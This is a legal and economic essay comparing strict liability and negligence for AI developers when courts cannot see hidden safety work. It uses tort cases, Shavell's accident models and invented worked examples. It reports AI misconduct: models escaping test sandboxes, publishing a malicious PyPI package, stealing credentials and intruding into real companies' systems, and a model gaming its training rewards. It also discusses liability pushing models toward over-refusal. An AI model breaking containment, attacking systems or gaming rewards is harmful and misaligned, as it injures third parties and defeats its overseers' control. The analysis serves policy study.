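# Strict liability versus negligence for AI developers when courts cannot observe safety investment

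## What each rule asks a court to find out, and what AI safety investment consists of

Tort law lets an injured person seek compensation in court from whoever caused the injury. Its two main rules for when the defendant must pay are negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, the defendant pays only if a court finds that it took less than due care, the level of care the law requires. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. For an AI developer, care means any spending or effort that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as testing a model before release or monitoring it afterwards. Much of this work happens inside the company, and some of it leaves little evidence for a court to examine later. Lawyers and economists disagree about which rule gives developers the better incentive to take care.

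### One accident under two rules

In 2026 Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the AI developer Anthropic, broke into a real company's systems during a test, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The model's task was to break into a fictional firm's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt said the model had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The model published a package containing hidden malicious code on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a malware scanner at a security company. The code copied the security company's credentials, and the model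 used them to get further into that company's infrastructure.

Suppose the security company sues Anthropic. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) lists the four elements of a negligence claim as duty, breach, causation and damages. Strict liability removes the need to prove breach. To prove it in a negligence case, the security company would have to name a precaution, show that Anthropic had not taken it, and persuade the court that a reasonable developer would have. Causation is also harder to prove under negligence, because the company must connect its loss to the missing precaution. Under strict liability it need only connect the loss to Anthropic's activity, though it must first convince the court that strict liability applies to that activity.

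This victim would have unusual help in proving breach. Anthropic listed measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: checking every route to the internet before the tests began, monitoring the logs in real time, and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Without such publications, a victim might not know there was anyone to sue. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations that suffered break-ins, and neither had noticed anything.

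Even so, the claim could fail before the court considered how careful Anthropic had been. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence law imposes a duty to guard against economic loss only in narrow circumstances. A court might treat stolen credentials and the cost of cleaning up after the theft as economic loss.

A similar accident that month would have given a plaintiff more trouble over breach. Models from OpenAI got out of a sealed test environment through a software flaw that nobody had known about, and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is easy to call an open internet connection careless. With an unknown flaw, the plaintiff has to explain what the developer should have done about it. Hugging Face's chief executive said that the company would not take legal action for the time being, according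 to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

### Due care and the Hand formula

American judges usually ask a jury whether the defendant behaved like a reasonably careful person in the circumstances. The best-known attempt to say what that means is by the judge Learned Hand. The dispute before Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving a precaution out if

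B < P × L.

Expected harm is the probability of a loss times its size. Economists apply the test to one precaution at a time, requiring a precaution when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose that checking the internet connections before a test costs $20,000 and cuts the chance of a $5 million break-in from 2% to 1%. The check prevents $50,000 of expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent. If the check cost $60,000, the developer could skip it without being negligent.

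A precaution can also work by making the loss smaller, as an attendant on the barge would have done in Hand's own case. Hand accepted that an attendant could probably not have stopped the barge from breaking loose. But the attendant would have found the leak, and two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep the barge afloat. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. He left open whether the same was true at night, when the custom of the harbour might decide.

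Industry custom still matters a good deal. Courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, and breach of a safety statute can be conclusive. Courts also ask less than the formula would allow. Weil observes that when a heavy car hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to be similarly narrow with AI, checking whether the company used well-established safety practices but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. The industry has settled on few such practices so far, so this check would not yet require very much.

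### Where American law applies each rule

Negligence is the default, and Ramakrishnan writes that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The law on defective products is partly strict, but no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. The law professor Ryan Calo, interviewed in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, as families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT are now trying to do.

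Strict liability applies to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities. The usual example is blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even if the crew does everything right. Many courts decide what belongs on the list with six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. The factors are whether the risk of harm is high, whether the harm is likely to be great, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. A judge therefore has to consider what care can achieve in that activity generally, but not how careful the particular defendant was.

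Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI qualifies as ultrahazardous because its developers describe guardrails as imperfect. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage, and that a data breach may involve neither. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, and note that courts are reluctant to recognize new ultrahazardous activities.

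*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*, a standard case in American law schools, shows what is at stake in the classification. Posner (1990), in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company*, recounts that in January 1979 the chemical manufacturer American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, which is flammable and highly toxic, into a railroad tank car. The car leaked in a rail yard near Chicago, and the railroad that owned the yard spent $981,022.75 on the clean-up, according to the Northern District of Illinois' *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987). The railroad sued for negligence, alleging that Cyanamid had maintained the car carelessly, and for strict liability, alleging that shipping the chemical through a city was abnormally dangerous regardless of care. The trial judge ruled for the railroad on strict liability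 and wondered in the opinion why it had not also pressed its negligence claim.

The appeals court reversed. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that a carefully maintained tank car hardly ever leaks, that someone's carelessness had caused this spill, and that negligence law could deal with carelessness. *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) sets out his reasoning at length. Posner also had to explain why the case differed from an earlier one in Washington State, where the court had imposed strict liability after a gasoline tanker exploded. An explosion can destroy the evidence of negligence, but there had been no explosion in the Chicago yard.

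But the plaintiff railroad then asked for judgment on negligence and did not get it. Cyanamid offered some evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car. Blame could also have fallen on Cyanamid, on the car's owner, on the railroad that had carried the car north, or even on the plaintiff. Sykes notes that when several parties have controlled what caused the damage, a victim may recover nothing under negligence because nobody can show which of them was at fault. The security company in the PyPI accident could have the same problem if Anthropic and Irregular each pointed to the misunderstanding between them.

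### What a frontier developer spends on safety

The safety work of a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models, is more varied than maintaining a tank car, which is a fairly well-defined job. The company runs evaluations, which are set tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. It also does red-teaming, in which people or other models attack the system to find failures. It trains the model away from harmful behaviour and monitors what it does in testing and in use. It protects the model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards. It can delay a release to allow time for this work. All of it depends on employees who notice when something looks wrong and act on it.

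These measures can be expensive. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 it froze changes to its production training environments, the tasks its models practise on, for roughly a month while staff repaired them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

Years later, an outsider would find it much easier to prove whether a developer had done some kinds of this work than others. These kinds appear below roughly in order from easiest to hardest to prove.

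| Safety investment | Proving that it was done | Proving that it was done well |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed before release | Easy, from dated records | Harder: dates do not show how staff used the time |
| Security of model weights | Fairly easy, from access lists and network settings | Partly possible: an expert can test the defences, but only as they stand on the day |
| Monitoring | Fairly easy, from logs and alerts | Hard: nobody has a full list of what the monitors missed |
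| Evaluations | Fairly easy, from test reports | Hard: a reassuring score may come from a safe model or a weak test |
| Red-teaming | Fairly easy, from contracts and reports | Harder still: there is no set test to repeat |
| Safety training | Possible, from the developer's own training records | Very hard: it requires knowing how the model would have behaved without it |
| Staff judgment | Often impossible, since a decision may leave no record | Very hard |

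A test report shows that someone ran a test, but little about how much effort they put into it. Two teams can report the same score on the same evaluation even if one spent weeks improving the model's tools and instructions and the other accepted its first result. Effort is even harder to judge in red-teaming, because a team that barely looked for flaws can report finding none, just as a thorough team might.

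Anthropic's search for break-ins illustrates the gap between the two columns for monitoring. In July the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Anyone could have confirmed from the records that the review took place, and it looked thorough. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the review missed a set of transcripts, which included a fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August only because they were assembling material for an outside investigator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had its model review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found no further case as serious. A court that saw only the July review would have had decent evidence of diligence but no way to tell that the search was incomplete.

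Even the developer has trouble knowing how much its safety training achieves. Anthropic suspects that its repairs to the training environments prevented worse accidents. To find out how a model would behave without these protections, it trained one on 80 environments that models had exploited, or could exploit, to earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is evidence that flawed environments can do damage, but it does not establish how much harm the repairs averted in the models people use. An outsider could not repeat it without the company's environments and a comparable model.

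Staff judgment comes last because so much of it consists of noticing problems. In February, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, took this as a sign that it was learning to game its rewards, and discarded three days of training. If nobody had noticed, there would have been no decision for a lawyer to find. Even when a record exists, it sometimes proves little. Human reviewers at the company wrongly dismissed some of the flawed environments that its automated monitors had flagged. A log can show that a reviewer dismissed a warning, but not how carefully the reviewer considered it.

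### Observable and verifiable care

Economists distinguish between observable and verifiable care. Care is observable if someone other than the person taking it, such as a colleague or a business partner, can tell whether it happened, and verifiable if someone can prove in court whether it happened. Sykes gives the example of a driver glancing in the mirror before changing lanes. A passenger might have seen the glance, which makes it observable, but after a crash a court can seldom establish whether it happened. Hand's barge attendant was an easier case because the court could find out whether he was aboard.

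Hidden care is care that affects the risk but that nobody can prove reliably in court. At an AI developer, much of it may be visible to employees. An engineer often knows which colleagues test thoroughly and which reviewers disregard warnings. Outsiders can sometimes see nearly as much. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, signed an agreement to investigate the Claude incidents. Anthropic says the agreement allows METR to read transcripts from outside the period in question and interview employees, who may share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that by October METR's researchers had employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. Such an investigator might well conclude that a review had been slack. That would be verifiable only if the evidence reached a court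 in a form that a judge or jury could weigh against the company's own experts.

Courts can sometimes make up for missing evidence by inferring carelessness from the accident itself. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably find fault without looking at the underlying data. Ramakrishnan similarly expects that a victim of egregious model behaviour could usually find enough evidence to get a negligence claim before a jury, though the cost of doing so may lower the settlement or discourage the suit. The inference is only as reliable as the assumption that careful developers do not have such accidents. That assumption is plausible when a test machine was left connected to the internet, but much less so when a model escapes through a previously unknown flaw.

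## The accident model when courts see all care

Economists usually compare the two rules in a small mathematical model of an accident. The version here follows Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey by an economist at Harvard Law School. A developer spends x dollars on care. The probability of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h. Expected harm is therefore p(x)h, and the total cost to society is

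x + p(x)h.

The best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. Below x*, another dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and above x* it prevents less. Comparing each additional dollar of care with the expected harm it prevents is the marginal form of the Hand formula.

Moderate care can be better than high care. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives an example in which an accident would cause a loss of 100. The probability of an accident is 15% with no care, 10% with moderate care costing 3, and 8% with high care costing 6. Total costs, meaning the cost of care plus expected harm, are 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best. Moving from moderate to high care would add 3 in spending but reduce expected harm by only 2.

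The basic model assumes that only the developer can affect the risk. The developer is risk-neutral, so it treats a 10% chance of paying $100,000 the same as a certain bill of $10,000. It can pay whatever it owes, damages equal the harm, and lawsuits cost nothing. For now, the model also assumes that courts can see all the care the developer takes.

### Why both rules lead to the best care

If nobody were ever liable, the developer would pay for care and get nothing back for it. It would spend nothing.

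Under strict liability, the developer pays x for its care and h whenever an accident happens, so its expected cost is x + p(x)h. Society wants to minimize the same sum, so the developer chooses x*.

Under negligence, suppose the court sets due care at x*. A developer that spends at least x* owes no damages and pays only for care, so the cheapest way to comply is to spend exactly x*. A developer that spends less is liable for any accident, and its expected cost is x + p(x)h. Because x* minimizes this sum, the cost cannot be lower than x* + p(x*)h, which is more than x* as long as some risk remains. Complying is therefore cheaper than taking any lower level of care, and the developer again chooses x*.

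Brown first proved that both rules have this effect in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973). When harm happens despite due care, the developer pays for it under strict liability and the victims bear it under negligence. No developer in the model loses a negligence case, because every developer takes due care. Real defendants regularly lose such cases, so some of the model's assumptions must often fail.

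### A developer with two precautions

The proof also holds when care consists of several precautions. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause one accident, with harm of $100 million. It can take a visible precaution for $4 million, such as a round of tests with dated reports, and a hidden one for $3 million, such as giving staff the time to follow up warnings properly. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A court could normally see only the visible precaution, but in this version it sees both.

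| Precautions taken | Cost of care | Accident probability | Expected harm | Total social cost | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 20% | $20m | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| Visible only | $4m | 12% | $12m | $16m | $16m | $16m |
| Hidden only | $3m | 14% | $14m | $17m | $17m | $17m |
| Both | $7m | 6% | $6m | $13m | $13m | $7m |

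The visible precaution cuts the probability of an accident by eight percentage points whether or not the hidden one is in place, so it prevents $8 million of expected harm at a cost of $4 million. The hidden precaution cuts the probability by six points and prevents $6 million of expected harm at a cost of $3 million. Both are worth taking, and a court that knows these figures will require both. Taking both is then the developer's cheapest choice under either strict liability or negligence.

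Developers have a stronger incentive to add the hidden precaution under negligence than under strict liability. For a developer that already takes the visible precaution, adding the hidden one under strict liability cuts its costs by $3 million, from $16 million to $13 million. Under negligence, adding it saves $9 million, because the developer is also no longer liable for the accidents that remain.

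That extra incentive can cause wasteful spending if the court demands too much. Suppose the court also required a useless precaution costing $5 million. Full compliance would cost $12 million, while a developer that took only the two useful precautions would be liable and face an expected cost of $13 million, so it would take the useless precaution too. Under strict liability it would not, because the useless precaution would not reduce the damages it expected to pay.

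The negligence column sets costs a little too high for careless developers because it makes them pay for every accident. A real plaintiff has to show that the missing precaution caused the loss. If courts could determine this perfectly, a developer with only the visible precaution would pay for the six points of risk that the hidden one would have removed, not all twelve, and its cost would be $10 million instead of $16 million. The cost would be $11 million with only the hidden precaution and $14 million with neither. Taking both, at $7 million, is still cheapest.

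### What the court must know

Although the two rules produce the same care here, they ask for very different amounts of information.

| What the court must establish | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| That the developer's activity caused the harm | Yes | Yes |
| How large the harm was | Yes | Yes |
| Which precautions the developer took | No | Yes |
| What each available precaution would have cost | No | Yes |
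| How much each would have reduced the risk | No | Yes |

Under strict liability, a court that knows the developer caused the accident needs only one more figure, the $100 million. Under negligence, it needs almost everything in the running example, including the probability of accidents under combinations of precautions that the developer never tried. A court that overestimates the cost of training staff, or underestimates what the training achieves, will set due care too low.

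The developer usually knows more about these things than a court does, and under strict liability it makes the comparison itself. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) traces the idea to Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1881 that the safest way to secure care may be to "throw the risk upon the person who decides what precautions shall be taken". *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) applies the same reasoning to AI, where a court applying negligence would have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

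The advantage is smaller when victims could have protected themselves. A victim who expects full compensation has no financial reason to take care, so the usual form of strict liability denies damages to careless victims. A court would then need to know the best level of care for the victim instead of the developer. For example, it would have to decide whether a hacked company should have updated its software.

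### How many models to release

Careful developers still cause some accidents, and the number depends on both how much they do (their activity level) and how carefully they do it. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) added activity level to the model and found that the two rules no longer give the same result.

Let z be the number of releases and b(z) the developer's total benefit from them, with each further release worth a little less than the one before. If each release needs care costing x and causes expected harm p(x)h, society wants to maximize

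b(z) − z(x + p(x)h).

Care should still be x*. The developer should keep releasing models until the benefit of one more falls to x* + p(x*)h, the full social cost of a release. A strictly liable developer does this because it pays for both care and expected harm. Under negligence, a developer that takes due care pays only x*, so it keeps releasing models until the benefit of one more falls to x*. It therefore releases too many, and the excess tends to be larger when more risk remains after due care.

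In the running example, each release costs a careful developer $7 million under negligence and $13 million under strict liability. Suppose one more release would be worth $10 million to the developer. Under negligence, it releases the model and makes $3 million, but other people bear $6 million of expected harm, so society is $3 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $3 million, so it does not release the model.

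The same effect reaches customers through prices. Shavell imagines taxi drivers who take due care but still sometimes hit a pedestrian. Under negligence, fares do not include the cost of these injuries, so rides are too cheap and people take too many. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of the injuries. A company selling access to an AI model would have to raise its prices in the same way under strict liability.

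How well negligence works depends on whether the victims are strangers or customers. In Shavell's example of food poisoning at restaurants, diners who know the risk weigh it when deciding whether to eat out, so they eat out the right amount even if careful restaurants owe them nothing. Diners who underestimate the risk eat out too often. By the same logic, negligence would work better for a chatbot's users if they understood its dangers. Their understanding would not help a stranger such as the security company hit through PyPI, which was not the developer's customer and had no purchase decision in which to weigh the risk.

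Shavell proves that when victims can also choose how much to expose themselves, no rule that depends only on the harm and the care each side took can lead both sides to choose the right levels of care and activity. Each side would have to bear the whole loss to choose the right level of activity. Strict liability is then the better rule if limiting injurers' activity matters more, and negligence is better if limiting victims' activity matters more.

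The difference between the rules also shrinks when due care removes nearly all the risk. If the two precautions together cut the accident probability to 0.1%, the expected harm would be only $100,000, and a release would cost the developer $7 million under negligence and $7.1 million under strict liability. Posner thought that carefully maintained tank cars posed a similarly small remaining risk.

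In his 2018 article Shavell therefore approves of courts asking whether an activity stays dangerous when people do it carefully. He objects to their other main requirement, that the activity be uncommon. He argues that if strict liability would make one blasting firm safer, it would do so no matter how many other firms were blasting nearby. He looked for a similar requirement in other countries and found none. The requirement could matter a good deal for AI, because the latest *Restatement* rules out strict liability for activities in common usage, and Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to more and more developers.

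This analysis assumes that a negligence court judges only how carefully a developer released a model, not whether it should have released the model at all. Ramakrishnan disputes this assumption. Shavell argues that negligence is limited in this way because courts would struggle to work out the right amount of an activity, or even how much of it a defendant had done.

### Benefits that go to other people

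The common complaint that strict liability discourages useful activities is not an objection to it in the model so far. The release was worth $10 million to the developer but cost society $13 million. An English judge took a similar view in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), which Ramakrishnan cites, reasoning that if a dangerous machine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does, its owner should not be running it.

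The complaint is stronger when some of the benefits go to people who do not pay the developer. Suppose the same release would also be worth $5 million to outsiders, perhaps because researchers can build on it. The total benefit is then $15 million and the social cost is $13 million, so the release should go ahead. A strictly liable developer still compares its own $10 million with $13 million and does not release. Under negligence, it compares $10 million with $7 million and releases, which is now the right decision.

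Under negligence, however, the developer's decision to release does not depend on how much the outsiders gain. If they gained only $2 million, the total benefit would be $12 million and the release would be a mistake, but the developer would still go ahead.

Shavell replies that developers should pay for the expected harm minus the external benefit. In his example, a blasting job causes $5,000 of harm and brings outsiders $1,000 of benefits, so the firm should pay $4,000. It would pay $5,000 under strict liability and nothing under negligence if it was careful. He concedes that neither rule is ideal by itself, since large harms favour strict liability and large external benefits favour negligence. Combining strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy would bring the firm's net payment to the correct $4,000.

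The same remedy works for the release. With a $5 million subsidy, the developer compares $15 million with $13 million and goes ahead. If outsiders gained only $2 million, the subsidy would be $2 million, and the developer would compare $12 million with $13 million and rightly hold back.

Weil agrees with Shavell, and lists grants, tax credits and prizes as better ways to reward AI development that benefits others. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies, and Weil sees little reason to add a hidden one by letting developers impose some of their risks on other people. The hidden subsidy would make sense only if liability destroyed more external benefit than it prevented harm, and if the government had no more precise way to reward the benefits. Weil also points out that developers may be able to make their systems much safer without making them much less useful, in which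 case liability would mostly lead them to do so.

Ramakrishnan has a practical and a theoretical answer. The practical one is that governments would struggle to run such a subsidy. They might not be able to do it even for cars, and the uses of a general-purpose AI model are far more varied and harder to predict. Ramakrishnan adds that liability has probably already driven some valuable products off the market, and gives vaccines as an example.

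The theoretical answer would apply even if the government got the size of the subsidy right. A developer decides both whether to release a model and how the model should respond to thousands of kinds of request. Ramakrishnan's example is a question about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask have good reasons, but a few might use the answer to harm themselves. If the developer has to pay whenever that happens, it may train the model to refuse far too often.

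Suppose, using invented numbers, that answering one such question is worth $1 to the developer and another $5 to the user, who pays a flat subscription. The answer also carries $3 of expected harm. The model should answer, since the total benefit of $6 exceeds the harm. But a strictly liable developer gains only $1 and expects to pay $3 in damages, so it has the model refuse. A $5 million subsidy for releasing the model wouldn't change that decision, because the developer receives it whether or not the model answers. The developer would let the model answer only if it were paid more than $2 for each answer.

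The argument for combining strict liability with a general subsidy has a gap. The proof that strict liability leads to the best care assumes that the developer bears the whole cost of care. Refusing to answer is a form of care, but in this example each refusal costs the developer $1 and the user $5. The developer ignores the user's loss and refuses too often, much as a careful developer under negligence releases too many models because it ignores the victims' losses.

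A subsidy could in principle target particular answers in particular circumstances, though Ramakrishnan thinks legislatures are unlikely to enact one and that running it would take a great deal of expertise. The government could instead reimburse developers after they lose lawsuits, but that would amount to a public compensation scheme for AI injuries, and victims might as well claim from it without suing a developer first.

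Under negligence, the developer would be liable for the dosage answer only if giving it was unjustified, so its interests would match society's. This works if the court can tell which answers were justified, which requires it to estimate the user's $5 benefit. Ramakrishnan admits that mistaken verdicts, legal costs and pressure to settle could make developers too cautious under negligence as well, and suggests that judges may need to dismiss many such claims early. An official setting a subsidy would have to estimate the same benefit, but could do it once for a whole class of answers instead of case by case.

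The dispute matters most for behaviour that is usually helpful but occasionally harmful, such as giving medical information or writing code, and much less for behaviour that helps nobody, such as breaking into a stranger's systems during a test. Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability carefully limited to clear malfunctions of this kind would largely avoid the objection, but would rather reach the same result through negligence law, by letting a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction itself.

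## The accident model when some care is hidden

Suppose a court can check that the developer ran a round of tests, which left dated reports, but nobody can later prove whether staff had time to follow up warnings properly. In a short comment on the basic model, Shavell points out that a court cannot include care it cannot observe in the standard of due care. Negligence therefore does not lead the developer to choose that care well, whereas strict liability does.

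A strictly liable developer saves money by doing anything that makes accidents rarer, even if no court observes it. Under negligence, the developer only has to meet the court's standard, which now covers just the tests.

| Precautions taken | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total social cost | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $20m | $20m | $20m | $20m |
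| Visible only | $4m | $12m | $16m | $16m | $4m |
| Hidden only | $3m | $14m | $17m | $17m | $17m |
| Both | $7m | $6m | $13m | $13m | $7m |

A strictly liable developer still takes both precautions, so only the negligence column differs from the version in which the court saw both. Under negligence, the developer's cheapest choice is to run only the tests, at a cost of $4 million. Adding the hidden precaution would raise its costs to $7 million, and the whole $6 million reduction in expected harm would go to the victims. The developer therefore skips a precaution that is worth twice what it costs, and the social cost stays at $16 million instead of falling to $13 million.

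Hidden care also worsens the problem of excessive releases. Under negligence, a release now costs the developer $4 million instead of $7 million, and costs society $16 million instead of $13 million. If the release is worth $10 million to the developer, the developer makes a profit of $6 million and leaves society $6 million worse off.

A court may be unable to assess care for several reasons. Some acts, like a glance in the mirror, leave no trace. A court may also not know that a precaution exists, and Shavell's 2018 article gives the example of a new test for predicting dangers at a blasting site. Or the court may know too little about a precaution's costs and benefits to judge it, as with a driver's choice of route. An earlier draft, *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* (Shavell, 2018), uses the example of texting while driving. Under negligence, drivers might text often because they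 expect victims to have trouble proving it. Under strict liability, they would have to pay for the harm they caused whether or not anyone could prove they were texting.

His example of a construction crane is closer to many safety decisions at an AI company. A court can see the crane, but a firm may still keep an old one because a victim would struggle to show a clear need for a new one. Similarly, a developer's records may show exactly which evaluation it ran, but not whether a better one existed and was worth the money.

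### What counts as care

Shavell observes that negligence fails to control hidden precautions for the same reason it fails to control activity level. Both affect the risk, but courts examine neither. Dari Mattiacci, in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, argues that care differs from activity level only in that courts examine it.

Dari Mattiacci gives the example of a man who can cycle home from work on a long, safe cycle track or on a shorter, more dangerous route beside the highway. Taking the highway route less often is both a reduction in a risky activity and a precaution that takes extra time. Because the usual definitions don't determine whether this is care or activity level, Dari Mattiacci defines care as whatever the negligence inquiry covers and activity level as everything else a party could do about the risk. On this view, the developer's hidden precaution counts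 as activity level, as does the number of models it releases. If courts began to judge release decisions, as Ramakrishnan thinks they can, those decisions would become care.

A wider inquiry would therefore improve the developer's incentives, but it costs money. In Dari Mattiacci's account, the legal system adds precautions to the inquiry as long as the improvement in behaviour is worth more than the added cost of gathering information, arguing about it and making mistakes. In the running example, letting the court observe the hidden precaution would save society $3 million per release. Suppose that doing so added $10 million to the cost of each trial, and that every accident led to a trial. With both precautions in place, accidents happen 6% of the time, so the expected cost would be only $600,000 per release. Even an expensive inquiry can be worthwhile if it gets the right answer, because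 courts look into care only after an accident.

Strict liability would produce the same $3 million saving without the inquiry. But it has its own administrative cost, because a developer has to compensate someone after every accident, while a careful developer under a perfectly working negligence rule never pays. In Dari Mattiacci's analysis, strict liability looks better when the injurer's unexamined conduct does more damage than the victim's would, and when the injurer's precautions are harder to verify than the victim's, but the cost of moving money from injurers to victims counts against it.

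The choice between negligence and strict liability therefore depends on more than how dangerous an activity is. Dari Mattiacci imagines a very dangerous nineteenth-century railway whose precautions a court could easily check, though it had little idea how carefully people crossed the tracks. Negligence suits that case because the court can hold the railway to proper care, while pedestrians still have a reason to look out for themselves. If the court could easily check the victims' care but not the injurer's, even a moderately dangerous activity could call for strict liability. Dari Mattiacci suggests that this may explain why the law on industrial accidents and defective products moved towards strict liability as technology became more complex. The paper does not test this explanation against others, but the reasoning fits an AI developer whose safety training outsiders can hardly assess.

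### Who loses when nobody can prove anything

The negligence column in the table assumes that the victim must prove the developer did not take the hidden precaution. If no evidence exists, the victim cannot prove this, so the burden of proof decides the case and the developer pays nothing. The same would happen in every other case about that precaution.

If the developer has to prove that it took the hidden precaution, it loses after every accident, because it has no evidence either. A developer with only the visible precaution expects to pay $16 million in care and damages, and one with both expects to pay $13 million. The developer therefore takes both precautions, as it would under strict liability, where the figures are the same. *Liability Rules under Evidentiary Uncertainty* (Fluet, 2006) makes the more general point that negligence becomes indistinguishable from strict liability as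 courts demand more and more evidence from the injurer.

The two rules still differ in what the court declares. If the developer bears the burden of proof, the court would find it negligent after every accident, even if it had taken all due care. The developer would therefore create reliable evidence of the hidden precaution if doing so cost less than $6 million, the amount of expected damages it would avoid. If the victim bears the burden, a developer that skips the precaution has no reason to keep records, since they could only be used against it.

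### How good the evidence has to be

Courts usually have some evidence of hidden care, but it is unreliable. An employee may testify that nobody had time to look at the alerts, or an expert may find signs of haste in the logs. Shavell notes that if injurers think a court might overlook a kind of care, they may still have some incentive to take it, but too little. The running example shows how much detection is enough.

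Let q be the chance that, after an accident, the court detects that the hidden precaution was missing. Let e be the chance that it wrongly finds the precaution missing when the developer in fact took it. Assume that the court always judges the visible precaution correctly and that a developer found careless pays for the whole accident. In millions of dollars, the developer's expected cost is

4 + 12q with the visible precaution only,

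7 + 6e with both.

The $12 million and $6 million are the expected harm without and with the hidden precaution. The developer takes it when 7 + 6e is less than 4 + 12q, which means when

12q − 6e > 3.

If the court never blames a careful developer, e is zero and q has to exceed 25%, so a court that misses seven lapses out of ten would still provide enough incentive.

The threshold is so low because the hidden precaution reduces the developer's expected liability in two ways, which correspond to the two terms when the left-hand side is written as 6q + 6(q − e). First, the precaution prevents accidents that would have caused $6 million of expected harm, and the developer would have paid for a share q of them. Second, the remaining accidents cause another $6 million of expected harm, and the precaution lowers the developer's chance of paying for them from q to e.

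| Chance of detecting a missing precaution (q) | Chance of a wrongful finding (e) | Damages saved by the hidden precaution | Does the developer take it at $3m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $0 | No |
| 30% | 0% | $3.6m | Yes |
| 30% | 20% | $2.4m | No |
| 40% | 40% | $2.4m | No |
| 60% | 40% | $4.8m | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | $6m | Yes |
| 100% | 0% | $12m | Yes |

In the top row, the court has no evidence and the victim bears the burden of proof. The row with 100% in both columns is the same case, except that the developer bears the burden. In the bottom row, the court sees everything.

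Wrongful findings weaken the incentive to take the precaution because they reduce the reward for being careful. Each increase of ten percentage points in e raises the detection rate needed to induce the precaution by five points. When q equals e, the verdict does not depend on what the developer did. The developer then faces something like strict liability in a random share of cases, and takes the precaution only if that share is more than half.

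The amount of damages matters as much as the quality of the evidence. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, distinguishes full damages, which cover the whole harm, from incremental damages, which cover only the harm that compliance would have avoided. It notes that courts sometimes award full damages when carelessness only raised the chance of an accident, because nobody can tell whether the accident would have happened anyway. With incremental damages and no wrongful findings, a developer without the hidden precaution would face a cost of 4 + 6q instead of 4 + 12q, and q would have to exceed 50% for the precaution to be worth taking. The 25% threshold depends on courts making a careless developer pay for some accidents it could not have prevented.

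### Why uncertainty can also cause too much care

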